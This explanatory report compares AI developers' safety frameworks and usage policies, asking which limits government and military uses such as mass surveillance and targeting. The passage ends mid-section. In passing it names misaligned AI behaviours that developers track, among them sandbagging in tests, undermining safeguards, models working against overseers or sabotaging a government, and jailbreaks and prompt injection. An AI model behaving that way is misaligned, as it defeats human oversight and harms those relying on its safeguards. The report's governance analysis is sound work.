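# Safety frameworks and usage policies as rules for government use of AI

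## The two kinds of rule AI developers write for themselves

Companies that develop the most capable AI models publish two kinds of rule about them. A safety framework is a developer's policy for managing catastrophic risk from its models. It sets out what the company will do, and what protections it will put in place, once a model could help cause a disaster. A usage policy lists what customers may not do with the models. Since 2025 those customers have included the US Department of Defense (the Pentagon, which the administration also calls the Department of War). It is not obvious which document, if either, limits what a government does with a model it has bought.

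A user might ask Claude, the model that the US company Anthropic develops, for help making a pathogen spread more easily. An analyst at a government agency might ask it to go through the records of several million citizens, pick out everyone with certain associations and put together a file on each.

Anthropic's safety framework, the *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), describes AI systems that could significantly help people with no more than, say, an undergraduate science degree to make and use biological weapons. It commits the company to maintaining defences for such models, including classifiers, which are programs that scan requests and answers and block the dangerous ones. The ban on requesting such help is not in the framework but in Anthropic's *Usage Policy*, which forbids users to design biological weapons or to modify a pathogen so that it spreads more easily.

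Only Anthropic's usage policy applies to the citizens' records. It forbids users to track people without their consent, including by analysing data already collected, or to compile dossiers to surveil them. The framework has no threshold for surveillance of any scale. According to Anthropic's transparency page, the thresholds cover chemical and biological weapons production, misaligned AI systems (roughly, systems that pursue aims their developers did not intend) in high-stakes settings, and automated research in key domains such as AI itself.

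The usage policy also allows Anthropic to sign contracts with "certain governmental customers" that tailor the restrictions to the customer's public mission and legal authorities, provided that Anthropic judges the contract's restrictions and safeguards adequate. In the case of the records, then, the only company rule restricting the agency is one that Anthropic and the agency can renegotiate. Government agencies search records all the time, so this case is much more common than one involving a pathogen.

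### Terms

*International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2025), a synthesis of research by an international group of experts, describes safety frameworks as policies on how companies plan to test, monitor and control their most capable models before deployment. They usually include evaluations of what a model can do, capability thresholds, security measures against theft of the model, and responses that can range from restricting access to halting development. A capability threshold describes a level of dangerous ability at which a model needs stronger protections.

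Anthropic reserves the word "catastrophic" for the most severe potential harms from advanced AI, such as existential threats and the fundamental destabilization of global systems. For newly invented biological and chemical weapons, it has in mind events at least as bad as COVID-19. A wrongful arrest falls far short of that, and presumably so would ten thousand wrongful arrests. Anthropic writes that catastrophic risks are not the only ones it considers important, and it leaves other concerns to its usage policy and its research on societal impacts.

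Anthropic also calls the framework voluntary, but it keeps a separate document, the Frontier Compliance Framework, to meet legal requirements, including SB 53, California's law on frontier AI developers. Anthropic says this second document covers some risks for which the voluntary framework has no threshold, such as offensive hacking and harmful manipulation. Neither document lists surveillance by a customer.

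A usage policy, which some companies call an acceptable use policy, binds customers through the contract under which they pay for and use a model. Most customers accept the developer's standard terms, which incorporate the usage policy unchanged, but a large customer can negotiate. A government exception is a negotiated contract term that loosens or replaces parts of the usage policy for a government customer.

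Safeguards are the technical measures that limit what a deployed model does, such as refusals trained into the model, classifiers, and monitoring of how people use it. The same safeguard can serve both the safety framework and the usage policy. A classifier that blocks a question about pathogens helps Anthropic keep the promise in its framework and enforce the ban in its usage policy. But rules and safeguards do not match one to one. Anthropic notes that running into a block does not by itself mean that a user has violated the policy, and it offers vetted users in some fields, such as cybersecurity and the life sciences, access with adjusted safeguards. A user can also break a rule that no classifier covers, and then the developer has to find out some other way.

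It is harder for developers to find out how people use their models on a classified network. This is a government computer system for secret information, separate from the public internet and open only to people with security clearance. The developer's ordinary staff cannot simply look at what users type there.

### How the two documents compare

The table compares Anthropic's two documents. Other developers' documents differ in their details (OpenAI's framework has a threshold for cybersecurity, for instance), but they also separate promises about models from rules for customers.

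| | Safety framework | Usage policy |
|---|---|---|
| What triggers it | A model reaches a capability threshold | A user does something on the prohibited list |
| Whom it binds | The developer, by its own promise | Anyone who submits inputs to the developer's products, unless a government contract sets other terms |
| Who may change it | The chief executive and a designated safety officer propose changes; the board approves them | The developer, for all customers; the developer and a government by agreement, for that government |
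| What follows a breach | Internal investigation, correction and reports to the board; public notice is optional | A warning, slower or limited access, suspension or termination |

A safety framework's requirements usually take effect because of a finding about a model, even if nobody has misused anything. In *Path to Astra*, published on September 1, 2026, OpenAI announced that its model Astra had met the "Critical" cybersecurity threshold of the company's Preparedness Framework. OpenAI had concluded that Astra, with the right tools and access, could find unknown security flaws and work out how to exploit them across many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step. That conclusion alone meant that the model needed stronger safeguards.

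A usage policy is based on how people use a model. Anthropic's *2026 Usage Policy update* (2026) drew on misuse the company had observed over the previous year in influence operations, weapons development and surveillance. Anthropic had seen state media outlets and government propaganda offices use Claude to run networks of fake accounts and fabricated news sites. No capability threshold prompted the update. The company already prohibited this activity, and it responded by gathering the scattered prohibitions into one section.

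The developer can change both kinds of rule, but under different conditions. Changes to Anthropic's framework need the approval of its board, which must consult the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body of financially disinterested trustees which can elect board members. Anthropic also promises to publish each new version by the day it takes effect, with a record of what changed. It issued nine versions between September 2023 and July 2026, five of them in 2026.

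The version of February 24, 2026 changed the most. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) still described the framework as a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm unless safeguards kept the risk below acceptable levels. The 2026 version separates the plans Anthropic expects to carry out whatever its competitors do from its recommendations for the whole industry, which it says it cannot commit to following alone. Anthropic argues that if one developer paused while others continued, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace. It still promises to delay development and deployment if it has, or is about to have, a highly capable model and has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one. The delay would last until Anthropic can make a strong case that the risk is contained, or until it no longer believes it has a significant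 lead.

*OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reported in August 2026 that OpenAI was also rewriting its Preparedness Framework, after Astra came close to the critical threshold for cybersecurity.

Anthropic updates its usage policy every year and emails its commercial customers when it does. The current text took effect on November 12, 2026. A government's terms can also change within a single contract, and the clause that permits this includes no promise to publish the result. An outsider can therefore compare any two versions of the framework line by line and still not know which usage rules apply to a particular agency.

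When a customer breaches a usage policy, the developer can cut off the customer's access. Only the developer can breach its own safety framework, and it also investigates those breaches. Under the current version of Anthropic's framework, staff can report suspected noncompliance anonymously, the company must look into each report, and the board receives quarterly updates. Anthropic also commissions an outside review about once a year, which checks only whether the company followed the framework's main procedures, not whether the outcomes were good.

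In October 2024, after a year under its first framework, Anthropic disclosed a handful of shortfalls that give an idea of the scale of a typical breach. For example, it completed one round of evaluations three days after the three-month interval ran out. The company judged that the lapses posed minimal risk, and in the next version it lengthened the interval to six months. There may have been good reasons for the change, which Anthropic said was meant to avoid rushed testing, but it shows that a developer can deal with a breach of its framework by rewriting the framework. A customer who breaks the usage policy doesn't have that option unless it is a government with some bargaining power.

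### From the first frameworks to the first military contracts

Anthropic's first framework took effect on September 19, 2023. According to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, by the AI governance research organisation GovAI, the company defined levels of capability, set required protections for each, and committed to pause development and deployment if it could not have the protections ready before a model reached the next level. GovAI adds that such frameworks later served as a foundation for regulation in California, New York and the European Union.

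By November 2025, at least 12 companies had published or announced frameworks, more than half of them during that year. Bengio and colleagues list Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Magic, Naver, Meta, G42, Cohere, Microsoft, Amazon, xAI and Nvidia.

The military contracts arrived during this spread. On July 14, 2025, the Pentagon's Chief Digital and AI Office announced awards to Anthropic, Google and xAI worth up to $200 million each, a month after an equal award to OpenAI, according to Breaking Defense's *Anthropic, Google and xAI win $200M each from Pentagon AI chief* (2025). The office wanted "agentic" AI, which carries out tasks as well as producing text, for use "across a variety of mission areas", which it did not specify. On the same day, xAI said that every federal department, agency or office could now buy its products, according to Axios' *Musk's xAI announces $200 million contract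 with Pentagon* (2025).

All four suppliers are on the list of companies with safety frameworks (Google through its AI laboratory, Google DeepMind). So the Pentagon was buying from developers that had made public promises about catastrophic risk, though those promises may not have been relevant to how it meant to use the models.

### Which document limits a government?

On a plain reading of Anthropic's texts, its safety framework places duties only on the company, while its usage policy places duties on customers, including government agencies that buy access on standard terms. If an agency negotiates an exception, the contract sets the limit, and if the contract permits any lawful use, the only limit is the law. This helps explain why the 2026 dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon was over contract terms.

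The framework deals with contracts in one place. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Officer, the staff member in charge of carrying out the framework, must review major contracts for consistency with it. This review could matter a good deal if a government wanted, for example, a model without its protections against biological weapons. It seems unlikely to matter for the search through citizens' records, because the framework has no provision on surveillance.

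Whether a developer complied with its framework is therefore a separate question from whether the framework, or anything else, prevented harm. Anthropic breached its framework in 2024 by running evaluations late, but no harm was apparent. The records search could cause harm without a breach. Anthropic could test its model on schedule, keep its classifiers against biological weapons running, publish its Risk Report (the periodic public assessment of catastrophic risk that the framework has required since February 2026) and pass its annual outside review. Meanwhile, an agency under a contract with tailored terms could use the same model to build files on several million people. Anthropic could then truthfully say that it had complied fully with its framework, though its compliance would not have helped the people in the files.

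Safety frameworks do not test whether a government's use of a model is harmless, so compliance with one is not evidence that it is. This is not in itself a criticism of the frameworks, which serve a different purpose.

Even for the harms a framework covers, complying with it does not guarantee prevention. Anthropic expects to keep meeting its own standard for protections against biological weapons but says it can give no guarantees, because attackers adapt. Bengio and colleagues examined figures that developers reported on prompt injection for major models released between April 2024 and July 2025. In these attacks, an attacker feeds a model inputs designed to get around its safeguards. The success rate had been falling, but attackers who had ten tries still succeeded about half the time.

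## Which harms a safety framework counts

A developer cannot prepare for every harm a model might help someone cause, so each safety framework starts from a short list of threats. The later steps, including tests and protections, depend on that list. If a harm is not on it, the developer sets no threshold and runs no test for it.

### From a threat to a release decision

OpenAI's model Astra went through most of this process in August and September 2026, and the company published accounts along the way.

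OpenAI begins with a threat model, an account of who might cause severe harm with an AI model and how. In its *Preparedness Framework* (2025), the gravest cybersecurity threat is that someone acting alone could cause a catastrophe by hacking military systems, industrial systems or OpenAI's own infrastructure. A committee of company leaders, the Safety Advisory Group, approves each threat model.

OpenAI then describes two levels of ability that would make the threat real. A model at the "High" threshold significantly increases an existing risk, and one at the "Critical" threshold creates a new kind of threat with no ready precedent. In cybersecurity, a model reaches High if it can automate whole operations against reasonably well-defended targets, and Critical if it can invent a new kind of attack on a well-defended target and carry it out, given only a general goal.

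OpenAI then runs automated tests on every covered model before deployment, and decides in advance what score would suggest that the model has reached a threshold. To find out what a determined attacker could get out of the model, it tests at the highest settings and uses a version that almost never refuses. It still treats the result as a lower bound, because people may later find better ways to draw out the model's abilities. If the automated results leave doubt, the Safety Advisory Group can ask for a closer study, such as a laboratory experiment run by outsiders. The biological tests cover five stages of making and using a weapon: forming the idea, acquiring materials, producing the agent in quantity, preparing it for use and releasing it.

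The Group weighs all the evidence and does not decide on a score alone. Astra's early results were strong enough that OpenAI could not rule out the Critical level, and the company tightened its controls before it was certain.

A High model needs safeguards before release, and a Critical model needs them during development as well. In 2025 OpenAI had not yet worked out which safeguards would be good enough for a Critical model, so it wrote that it would halt further development until it had. It also expected to update the framework before any model reached that level. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes what the company did when it faced a model that might be Critical. For two weeks it stopped reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) on the models it meant to release next. It also put its largest planned training run on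 hold and tightened the isolation of its research computers. From August 7, when it decided that Astra might be Critical, it monitored all runs in which the model had tools. The monitoring used roughly 20% as much computing power as the work being monitored. Some work on Astra met the new requirements and continued. This was less than the full halt described in 2025, although OpenAI had not yet concluded that the model was Critical.

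Before a release, OpenAI staff write a report on the planned safeguards. The Safety Advisory Group judges whether the remaining risk is small enough and makes a recommendation. OpenAI's leadership then decides, and a board committee oversees the decision. Staff can argue that the model reliably refuses dangerous requests, that monitoring would catch a malicious user in time, or that the company has given access only to people who will not cause the harm in question. A customer's identity can therefore count as a safeguard, which matters when the customer is a government.

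Anthropic follows a similar order but promises fewer specifics. In the July 8, 2026 version of its framework, it writes that it cannot yet say in much detail which tests will show that a model has crossed a threshold, or which protections will then be enough. It now requires a strong argument that the risk is low, in place of its earlier lists of required controls. Every three to six months it sets out its reasoning in a Risk Report, which must also explain whether the benefits of its models justify the risks. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer decide whether the assessment is adequate and what it means for deployment. If the case for going ahead rests largely on the risk that competitors pose anyway, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust must also approve the report.

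### The threats on the lists

OpenAI published its *Frontier Governance Framework* in May 2026 to explain how it meets new laws, including California's law on frontier developers and the European Union's AI Act. In the announcement, OpenAI (2026) said its separate Preparedness Framework was still the foundation of its approach to the most serious risks.

| Document | Threats with thresholds that the developer tests for | Threats it names without a working threshold |
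|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, Responsible Scaling Policy 3.4 (July 2026) | Known types of chemical and biological weapon; novel types; misaligned AI systems in high-stakes settings; automated AI research | Automated research in other fields, such as energy, robotics and weapons |
| OpenAI, Preparedness Framework 2 (April 2025) | Biological and chemical weapons; cybersecurity; AI self-improvement | Long-range autonomy; sandbagging (deliberate underperformance in tests); self-replication; undermining of safeguards; nuclear and radiological weapons |
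| OpenAI, Frontier Governance Framework (May 2026) | Cyberattacks; chemical and biological weapons; loss of control, though most of its tiers are exploratory | Harmful manipulation; nuclear and radiological weapons |

The September 2025 version of Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework covers mostly the same risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, cyberattacks, automated AI research, and models that might work against their overseers. It also has a threshold for harmful manipulation, which it defines by a model's ability to change people's beliefs and behaviour in high-stakes settings.

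All three companies' lists of harms include weapons that a small group could make or use and AI systems that escape human control or improve themselves too fast, but none includes surveillance.

OpenAI's list may change soon. On August 18, 2026, OpenAI announced that it would revise the Preparedness Framework to bring monitoring, alignment and security together across training and deployment. The announcement did not mention misuse by governments. Two weeks later, OpenAI still applied the existing Critical threshold to Astra.

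### Testing mass surveillance against OpenAI's criteria

Surveillance could be missing from the lists because nobody at these companies thought of it. But OpenAI has published its criteria for choosing threats, so readers can check whether surveillance would qualify.

Suppose a government agency holds the phone locations, bank payments, travel bookings and messages of 300 million residents. It buys access to an AI model and has the model read everything, link the records to individuals and keep a running file on each person, with a flag for anyone who goes to protests. The model works as intended, and the agency got the data without hacking anyone.

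OpenAI tracks a threat only if it meets all five criteria below. The company defines "severe harm" as the death or grave injury of thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage.

| Criterion | What OpenAI requires | Mass surveillance by a state |
|---|---|---|
| Plausible | An identifiable causal path from frontier AI to severe harm | Passes only if the files lead to mass violence |
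| Measurable | Tests of capability that closely track the potential for the harm | Doubtful |
| Severe | A plausible scenario in which severe harm happens | Fails, with the same exception |
| Net new | An outcome that nobody could bring about at that scale, or for that cost, with the tools of 2021 | Passes |
| Instantaneous or irremediable | Harm that people feel at once, or that no feasible measure could put right | Depends on the state |

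The surveillance clearly does not meet the severity criterion. The agency is watching 300 million people, but no one has been killed or gravely injured, and there is no obvious economic damage. OpenAI's framework does not measure what the residents have lost, which is something like the freedom to meet, speak and organise without the government knowing.

The harm would be severe by anyone's definition if the agency passed its files to a police force that then killed thousands of the people in them. Governments have used population registers this way before. OpenAI asks only for a plausible scenario, so someone who wanted surveillance on the list could probably write one that passed. But only the killings would count as harm in that scenario. A programme that frightened millions of people away from protests without killing anyone would still not count, and mass imprisonment would count only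 on a generous reading of "grave injury".

Surveillance fits the description of a net new harm much better. States watched their populations long before 2021, but they could not employ enough people to read everything. Spending one hour a month on each of 300 million residents would take 3.6 billion hours a year, or about two million analysts working 1,800 hours each. A model removes that limit. OpenAI's wording explicitly covers outcomes that were previously out of reach because of their scale or cost, so surveillance seems to qualify fairly easily.

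Measurement is harder because reading, matching and summarising are ordinary abilities. A developer could, for example, give a model invented records and score how many it links to the right person, but a model that scored well would be just as suited to processing insurance claims. In the biological case, a test can show whether the model supplies knowledge that a novice lacks, whereas the agency lacked labour, which every capable model supplies. How much harm follows depends mostly on what data the agency has and what it wants to do with them, which no test of the model can measure.

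OpenAI has also declined to track nuclear and radiological weapons, a much deadlier threat, partly because the risk is hard to measure. It moved them to its list of research topics in 2025, explaining that nobody can fully study nuclear weapons development outside a classified setting. So the criterion isn't just a convenient way to exclude political harms.

The last criterion has the odd result that whether surveillance qualifies depends partly on a country's courts. If they are independent, a judge could stop the programme and order the agency to delete the files. The harm would also build up gradually, as people learned to be careful. Both facts count against tracking it. In a country where the government controls the courts, there may be no feasible remedy, and surveillance comes closer to qualifying. A developer would therefore have to judge the political institutions of each customer,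 or at least of the worst customer it could imagine. It would also have to consider that surveillance can weaken the remedies, since judges and journalists are among the 300 million.

OpenAI sets a lower bar for its Research Categories, the threats in the right-hand column of its row. These need only have the potential to "cause or contribute to" severe harm. Surveillance that helps a government find people to kill would seem to meet that bar. The criteria for tracking a threat explain why surveillance has no threshold, but they don't explain its absence from the research list, which looks more like a choice or an oversight.

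### A lower bar for harm, with the same result

Surveillance might count as a systemic risk under OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework if the size of the harm were the only obstacle. That document defines systemic risk to include risks that a model will materially contribute to more than 50 deaths, or to $1 billion of property damage or losses, from a single incident. Its financial threshold is at least a hundred times lower than the one in OpenAI's Preparedness Framework. OpenAI wrote the Frontier Governance Framework partly to satisfy California's law, which presumably explains the figures. TechSpot's *Anthropic wants AI models blocked only if they threaten over $1 billion* (2026) reported that a confidential draft of Anthropic's proposals to Congress contained a very similar threshold, which also counted serious injuries.

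The agency's programme doesn't count here either, because it has killed nobody and damaged no property. It also isn't a single incident like an explosion or a cyberattack. The agency updates its files every day for years, and no single update does much harm. Even if the programme eventually contributed to 50 deaths, somebody would have to show that they arose from one event.

There is some room in the wording, because OpenAI presents the figures as examples of severe harm and not as the whole definition. But a risk also has to fit one of the document's four categories:

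- Cyberattacks would cover an agency that used a model to break into phones on a large scale. Our agency already has its data.
- Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons are plainly irrelevant.
- Loss of control covers models that nobody can reliably direct or shut down. The agency's model does exactly what the agency tells it to do.
- Harmful manipulation covers the strategic distortion of human behaviour. This is the nearest fit, but gathering information about people is not the same as manipulating them.

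Anthropic sets no numerical bar, but it uses the word "catastrophic" narrowly. A surveillance programme in one country is not an existential threat, and it may well make the government that runs it more stable. Someone who thinks AI could make tyranny permanent across much of the world might reasonably call that catastrophic. Anthropic could agree and add surveillance to a Risk Report without amending the framework, because these reports must explain how it chooses which threats to assess and must cover "at a minimum" those in the framework. But the agency's programme matches none of the framework's four thresholds.

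### The passages closest to state power

Anthropic writes most directly about power between states in its threshold for automated research. The threshold covers AI that could fully automate, or dramatically accelerate, the work of large, top-tier research teams in fields where fast progress could threaten international security or quickly upset the global balance of power. Anthropic's examples of such fields are energy, robotics, weapons development and AI itself.

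It evaluates only one of these, AI research, and gives three reasons: current systems are probably best at this kind of work, progress in it is easier to assess, and faster AI research could by itself bring on all the other threats very quickly. The reasons are sensible enough, but weapons development remains a named concern without a test. A test of weapons research would also miss most military uses of AI. An army that uses an existing model to pick targets has not sped up any research, so its conduct would not count toward the threshold.

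Either of two developments would meet the threshold. The first is that Anthropic's models become able to replace all of its research scientists and engineers at no more than five times the cost. The second is that the company observes or expects AI progress at double the earlier rate, with automation plausibly responsible for much of the increase. The comparison is with both the rate Anthropic would expect without significant help from AI and the fastest rate it has seen without such help over at least three generations of models. Doubling means fitting two years of progress into one. If computing power and algorithmic efficiency each triple in a normal year, the combined gain is 3 × 3 = 9, so a year of doubled progress would bring a 9 × 9 = 81-fold gain.

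Anthropic has changed this definition more than once and admits that the threshold has been hard to put into practice. In July 2026 it decided that the threshold applies only if progress actually speeds up, not if AI tools merely make up for a slowdown elsewhere.

Four months later, Anthropic determined that it had met the threshold. Zinner (2026), in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, quotes a November 10 securities filing in which the company bases this determination on its overall rate of progress and what it expects from future models, not on observations of current ones. A day earlier, in the documentation for its newest released model, Claude Mythos 5.2, Anthropic had written that it did not think that model had met the threshold, but that it was uncertain. Zinner points out that both statements can be true, since one concerns a single model and the other the direction of the company's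 research.

The threshold that mentions the balance of power is no longer hypothetical. Nearly all the measures Anthropic plans for it concern the company's own laboratory. They include ambitious security research, comprehensive logs of AI development that other AI systems search for threats, and systematic checks on how its models behave. Anthropic also plans to get better at finding jailbreaks (ways of tricking a model past its safeguards) and to have an outside expert review its findings. These measures could make it harder for a foreign government to steal a model, but they do not limit what a government may do with a model it has bought.

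Anthropic goes further in its recommendations for the whole industry. It thinks a developer at this threshold should make a strong argument that no team of users will become significantly more likely to cause catastrophic harm by using the developer's products or stealing its models. This explicitly includes teams backed by top-tier states. It is probably the most important statement about governments in any of these documents, because it treats a state as a possible misuser as well as a possible thief. But Anthropic has not bound itself to these recommendations, and they cover only catastrophic harm. They would apply to a state that used Claude to design a new pathogen, but not to the agency with its 300 million files.

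Anthropic suggests that its threshold for misaligned systems may eventually apply to AI deployed within government, where a system with extensive access to sensitive assets could sabotage the government itself. For now, the company is mainly worried about its own use of AI. Its *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, claims that catastrophic harm from misaligned models is less likely in outside use than in use inside Anthropic.

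OpenAI's category of harmful manipulation is more obviously connected to politics. It covers influence operations, election interference and other campaigns to manipulate public opinion or undermine democratic processes. Using a model to write thousands of posts from invented citizens before an election would clearly fall into this category if a government did it.

OpenAI has set out capability tiers for its other three categories, but it has none for manipulation and calls its approach there exploratory. It thinks monitoring after deployment addresses these risks better than testing beforehand. That may be right, since an influence operation can consist entirely of harmless-looking posts and be recognizable only from the pattern of accounts and instructions. But without tiers, no finding about a model's ability to manipulate people can require stronger protections. Protection therefore depends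 on whether OpenAI can see what the customer is doing, which is harder on a classified network.

OpenAI tracked persuasion as a risk, with its own thresholds, in the first version of its Preparedness Framework. It removed the category in April 2025, arguing that persuasion did not fit the framework's definition of severe harm and that many of the related problems needed solutions across society. OpenAI now addresses persuasion through its Model Spec (a document on how its models should behave), limits on political campaigning and lobbying, and investigations of misuse. Fortune (2025) reported that several safety experts praised the April revision's clearer risk categories, while others, including former OpenAI employee Steven Adler, voiced concerns.

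OpenAI's handling of persuasion makes it less likely that surveillance was forgotten. The company had this political harm on its list, compared it with the new criteria and moved it to its rules for users. It would very likely have done the same with surveillance.

### What outside reviewers found

The most detailed grading of frameworks is *Evaluating AI Companies' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), by SaferAI, a non-profit that studies how AI companies manage risk. It scored twelve companies on 65 criteria drawn from risk management in safety-critical industries, covering how each company identifies, analyses and reduces risks and assigns responsibility for them. Scores ranged from 8% to 35%. A company that copied the best existing practice on every criterion would have scored only 52%.

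SaferAI found that the companies generally failed to search systematically for risks they had not already identified. A company that doesn't do this is unlikely to notice that it has left a risk out. The low scores for risk management do not themselves show that any particular risk is missing, and they predate Anthropic's February 2026 rewrite, which changed how the company chooses and reports on threats.

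GovAI reviewed that rewrite and thought that the Risk Reports would make Anthropic more transparent, but added that they still rely largely on self-reporting. This is especially true of scope, because Anthropic decides which risks are catastrophic, assesses them and writes up the result. Its framework provides for outside reviewers in some circumstances and asks them to address whether the report gives enough information on "the identified risks", how rigorous the analysis is, where they disagree and how the company could reduce those risks further. It does not ask them to look for threats the report left out, though they could presumably point one out, since the company promises not to restrict criticism beyond protecting confidential information.

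### The case for a narrow scope

Some of the companies' reasons for keeping their lists short are good. OpenAI says it set a high bar for severe harm so that the worst risks would get attention in proportion to their size, and that its other safety work deals with lesser harms. Anthropic also wants to keep its framework focused on the catastrophic risks it considers most important. A pandemic could kill millions of people, and the staff who test for biological weapons have limited time.

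A practical argument also applies, and seems stronger. A threshold is useful when it separates dangerous models from safe ones, because the developer can then hold back the dangerous ones until it has protections ready. If the ability to read and summarise records were a threshold, every capable model would have crossed it years ago. The developer would have to withhold all of them or, more likely, declare its existing safeguards sufficient and release them anyway. It is also unclear what the safeguard would be. A classifier can recognise a request for help with a pathogen from the text alone, but it cannot easily determine whether a police force asking about a suspect's travel has a warrant.

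GovAI makes a related point about Anthropic's decision to drop some of its earlier promises. It concludes that, on balance, being honest about constraints is better than keeping commitments the company won't follow in practice. If a company can't detect misuse by states, its promise to prevent that misuse might well be such a commitment.

This is a good argument against a capability threshold for surveillance, but a weaker one for leaving surveillance out of the frameworks altogether, because the companies do not keep strictly to measurable capabilities themselves. OpenAI lists harmful manipulation in the Frontier Governance Framework although it has no test for it and relies on monitoring instead. Anthropic heads its list "Capability or usage threshold", and its threshold for misaligned systems depends partly on whether people rely on a system heavily and give it access to sensitive assets.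 A framework could also include a threshold that a developer reaches when a customer starts using its models on the records of a whole population.

The disagreement over severity is harder to resolve. OpenAI counts deaths and dollars, a standard that different people can apply in roughly the same way and that avoids having to decide how many files wrongly kept on people equal one death. But the standard leaves out some harms no matter how large they grow. Surveillance of 600 million people adds nothing to the total, just like surveillance of 300 million. Critics can object to this without believing that surveillance is as bad as a pandemic, if they think that it gets worse as it spreads and that at some scale it should matter to a company that sells the means of doing it.

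A threshold based on use would still need regular information about what each large customer is doing, which frameworks do not now require. Developers gather that kind of information, where they can, to enforce their usage policies.

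## What a usage policy forbids and how it is enforced

A police force or an army that buys an AI model on standard terms faces very different rules depending on the seller. All four companies that won Pentagon contracts in the summer of 2025 publish a usage policy. Anthropic's goes into the most detail on surveillance and weapons. OpenAI's *Usage policies* (2026) leaves many government uses for the company to approve case by case, while Google's *Generative AI-Prohibited Use Policy* (2024) is a short list of general bans. SpaceXSI, formerly Elon Musk's xAI, bans no weapons by name except weapons of mass destruction (SpaceXSI 2026).

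| Developer and date | Surveillance and tracking | Law enforcement | Weapons and targeting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, effective November 12, 2026 | No tracking people without consent, even "through analysis of previously collected data" | No use to "make or suggest decisions in law enforcement" | No software for operating weapons, "including targeting, fire control, or engagement" |
| OpenAI, effective November 20, 2026 | No attempts to "aggregate, monitor, profile, or distribute" private information without the person's authorization | Not "without our review and approval" | No "weapons development, procurement, or use" |
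| Google, last modified December 17, 2024 | No content that "tracks or monitors people without their consent" | No specific rule | No specific rule, but a ban on facilitating "violence or the incitement of violence" |
| SpaceXSI, effective August 14, 2026 | No "espionage" or "stalking" | No specific rule | No developing "bioweapons, chemical weapons, or weapons of mass destruction" |

### A detective and a staff officer

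Anthropic's usage policy forbids a detective from using Claude to work out a suspect's past movements from phone records, even with a warrant. The policy requires the suspect's consent, and it lists monitoring in law enforcement investigations as an example of a banned use. The detective could still use Claude for legal research or to analyse crime figures that identify nobody.

The detective's department would need OpenAI's approval before using the company's models for any police work. This requirement is new. The October 2025 version of OpenAI's *Usage policies* required approval for national security and intelligence purposes, but that clause did not mention law enforcement. The current version also lists things customers may "never" do, such as identifying people in public spaces by their biometrics in real time, or using only personal traits or profiling to predict that someone will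 commit a crime. It's unclear how firm these bans are, because the document lets OpenAI grant exceptions to "certain restrictions" without listing them.

Google's ban on tracking people has no exemption for the police, so as written it covers the phone records. But Google may make exceptions where substantial public benefits outweigh the harm, and a police force could plausibly argue that catching a murderer meets that test. SpaceXSI forbids stalking, espionage, illegal activity and violations of privacy, but a search that a judge has approved is probably none of these.

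Anthropic's standard policy bans an army staff officer from using Claude to rank buildings for an air strike, because that is targeting. It would also ban much less violent military work, because it lists "battlefield management" as a form of tracking people without their consent, and enemy soldiers do not consent to being tracked. An army could hardly use Claude for ordinary battlefield intelligence without negotiating different terms.

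OpenAI also bans the use of weapons, but its usage policy refers to its Principles for National Security Partnerships, where it qualifies the ban by writing that targeting is "not categorically disallowed". Systems that automate much of the targeting process get closer scrutiny. People must make informed decisions about the type of target, the area and the length of the operation, but they don't have to approve each action the system takes. The principles could well permit the officer's request, since a person would read the ranking and then decide.

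SpaceXSI's usage policy does not mention conventional weapons or targeting. It does forbid customers to destroy property or to "critically harm" human life, and an air strike does both. The company presumably does not read its policy as banning air strikes, since it sells to the Pentagon. Google's general ban on violence is also unclear. When rules are this broad, neither military customers nor anyone else can tell from the text what the developer would object to.

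Precise wording can leave gaps as well. OpenAI's Principles rule out mass domestic surveillance, which OpenAI describes as "unauthorized or unconstrained" monitoring by a government of people within its jurisdiction. If a statute authorized the previous section's programme of files on 300 million residents and limited who could open them, the agency could argue that its monitoring was neither unauthorized nor unconstrained. It would have more trouble if it acted on its list of protesters, because OpenAI separately bars retaliation against people for lawfully exercising their rights. The ban on domestic surveillance would not cover the same programme if the 300 million people lived in another country.

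### How a policy becomes binding

Anthropic's *Commercial Terms of Service* incorporate the usage policy "by reference", which means the contract adopts the policy's whole text by naming it. A business accepts these terms by agreeing to them online or by starting to use the service. If it then breaks the policy, it breaches the contract.

The contract also gives Anthropic some means of detecting violations, because customers must cooperate with reasonable requests for information, including requests to verify who they are and how they use the models. If a third party sues Anthropic over a use that violated the policy, the customer must defend Anthropic and pay any resulting award.

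Anthropic may suspend a customer if it "reasonably believes" that the customer is violating the policy. It does not have to prove the violation first, and it owes nothing for losses the suspension causes. To end the contract, Anthropic must give 30 days' notice, whether it cites a serious breach or gives no reason. If it cites a serious breach, the customer can keep the contract by fixing the problem within those 30 days.

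SpaceXSI's *Terms of Service* (2026) for business customers follow a similar pattern. The company may throttle or block particular requests without warning. Before suspending a customer for misuse, it must generally allow at least two business days to fix the problem, unless the activity is illegal, the security risk is urgent or the customer has repeatedly broken the terms. A business that builds the models into its own product must also hold its users to rules at least as protective. This matters for governments because they often get AI through a contractor's software and may never deal with the developer directly.

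Developers can change these rules without asking their customers, who can stop using the service if they dislike the new ones. An update to Anthropic's terms takes effect 30 days after the company posts it, while any other amendment needs both parties' signatures. Anthropic published its latest usage policy on October 8, 2026, 35 days before it took effect, and OpenAI gave 30 days' notice of its revision that autumn.

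A developer may have less freedom to change its usage policy when the customer is a government. In its terms for US federal buyers, xAI attached the policy to the contract as an exhibit and reserved only the right to update it "non-materially". So the company could not significantly loosen or tighten the policy on its own. If it found agencies using its models in a harmful way it had not foreseen, it would presumably need the government's agreement to ban the practice.

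### What it takes to enforce a rule

To enforce its policy, a developer has to see what a customer is doing, recognise it as a violation and be willing to cut the customer off.

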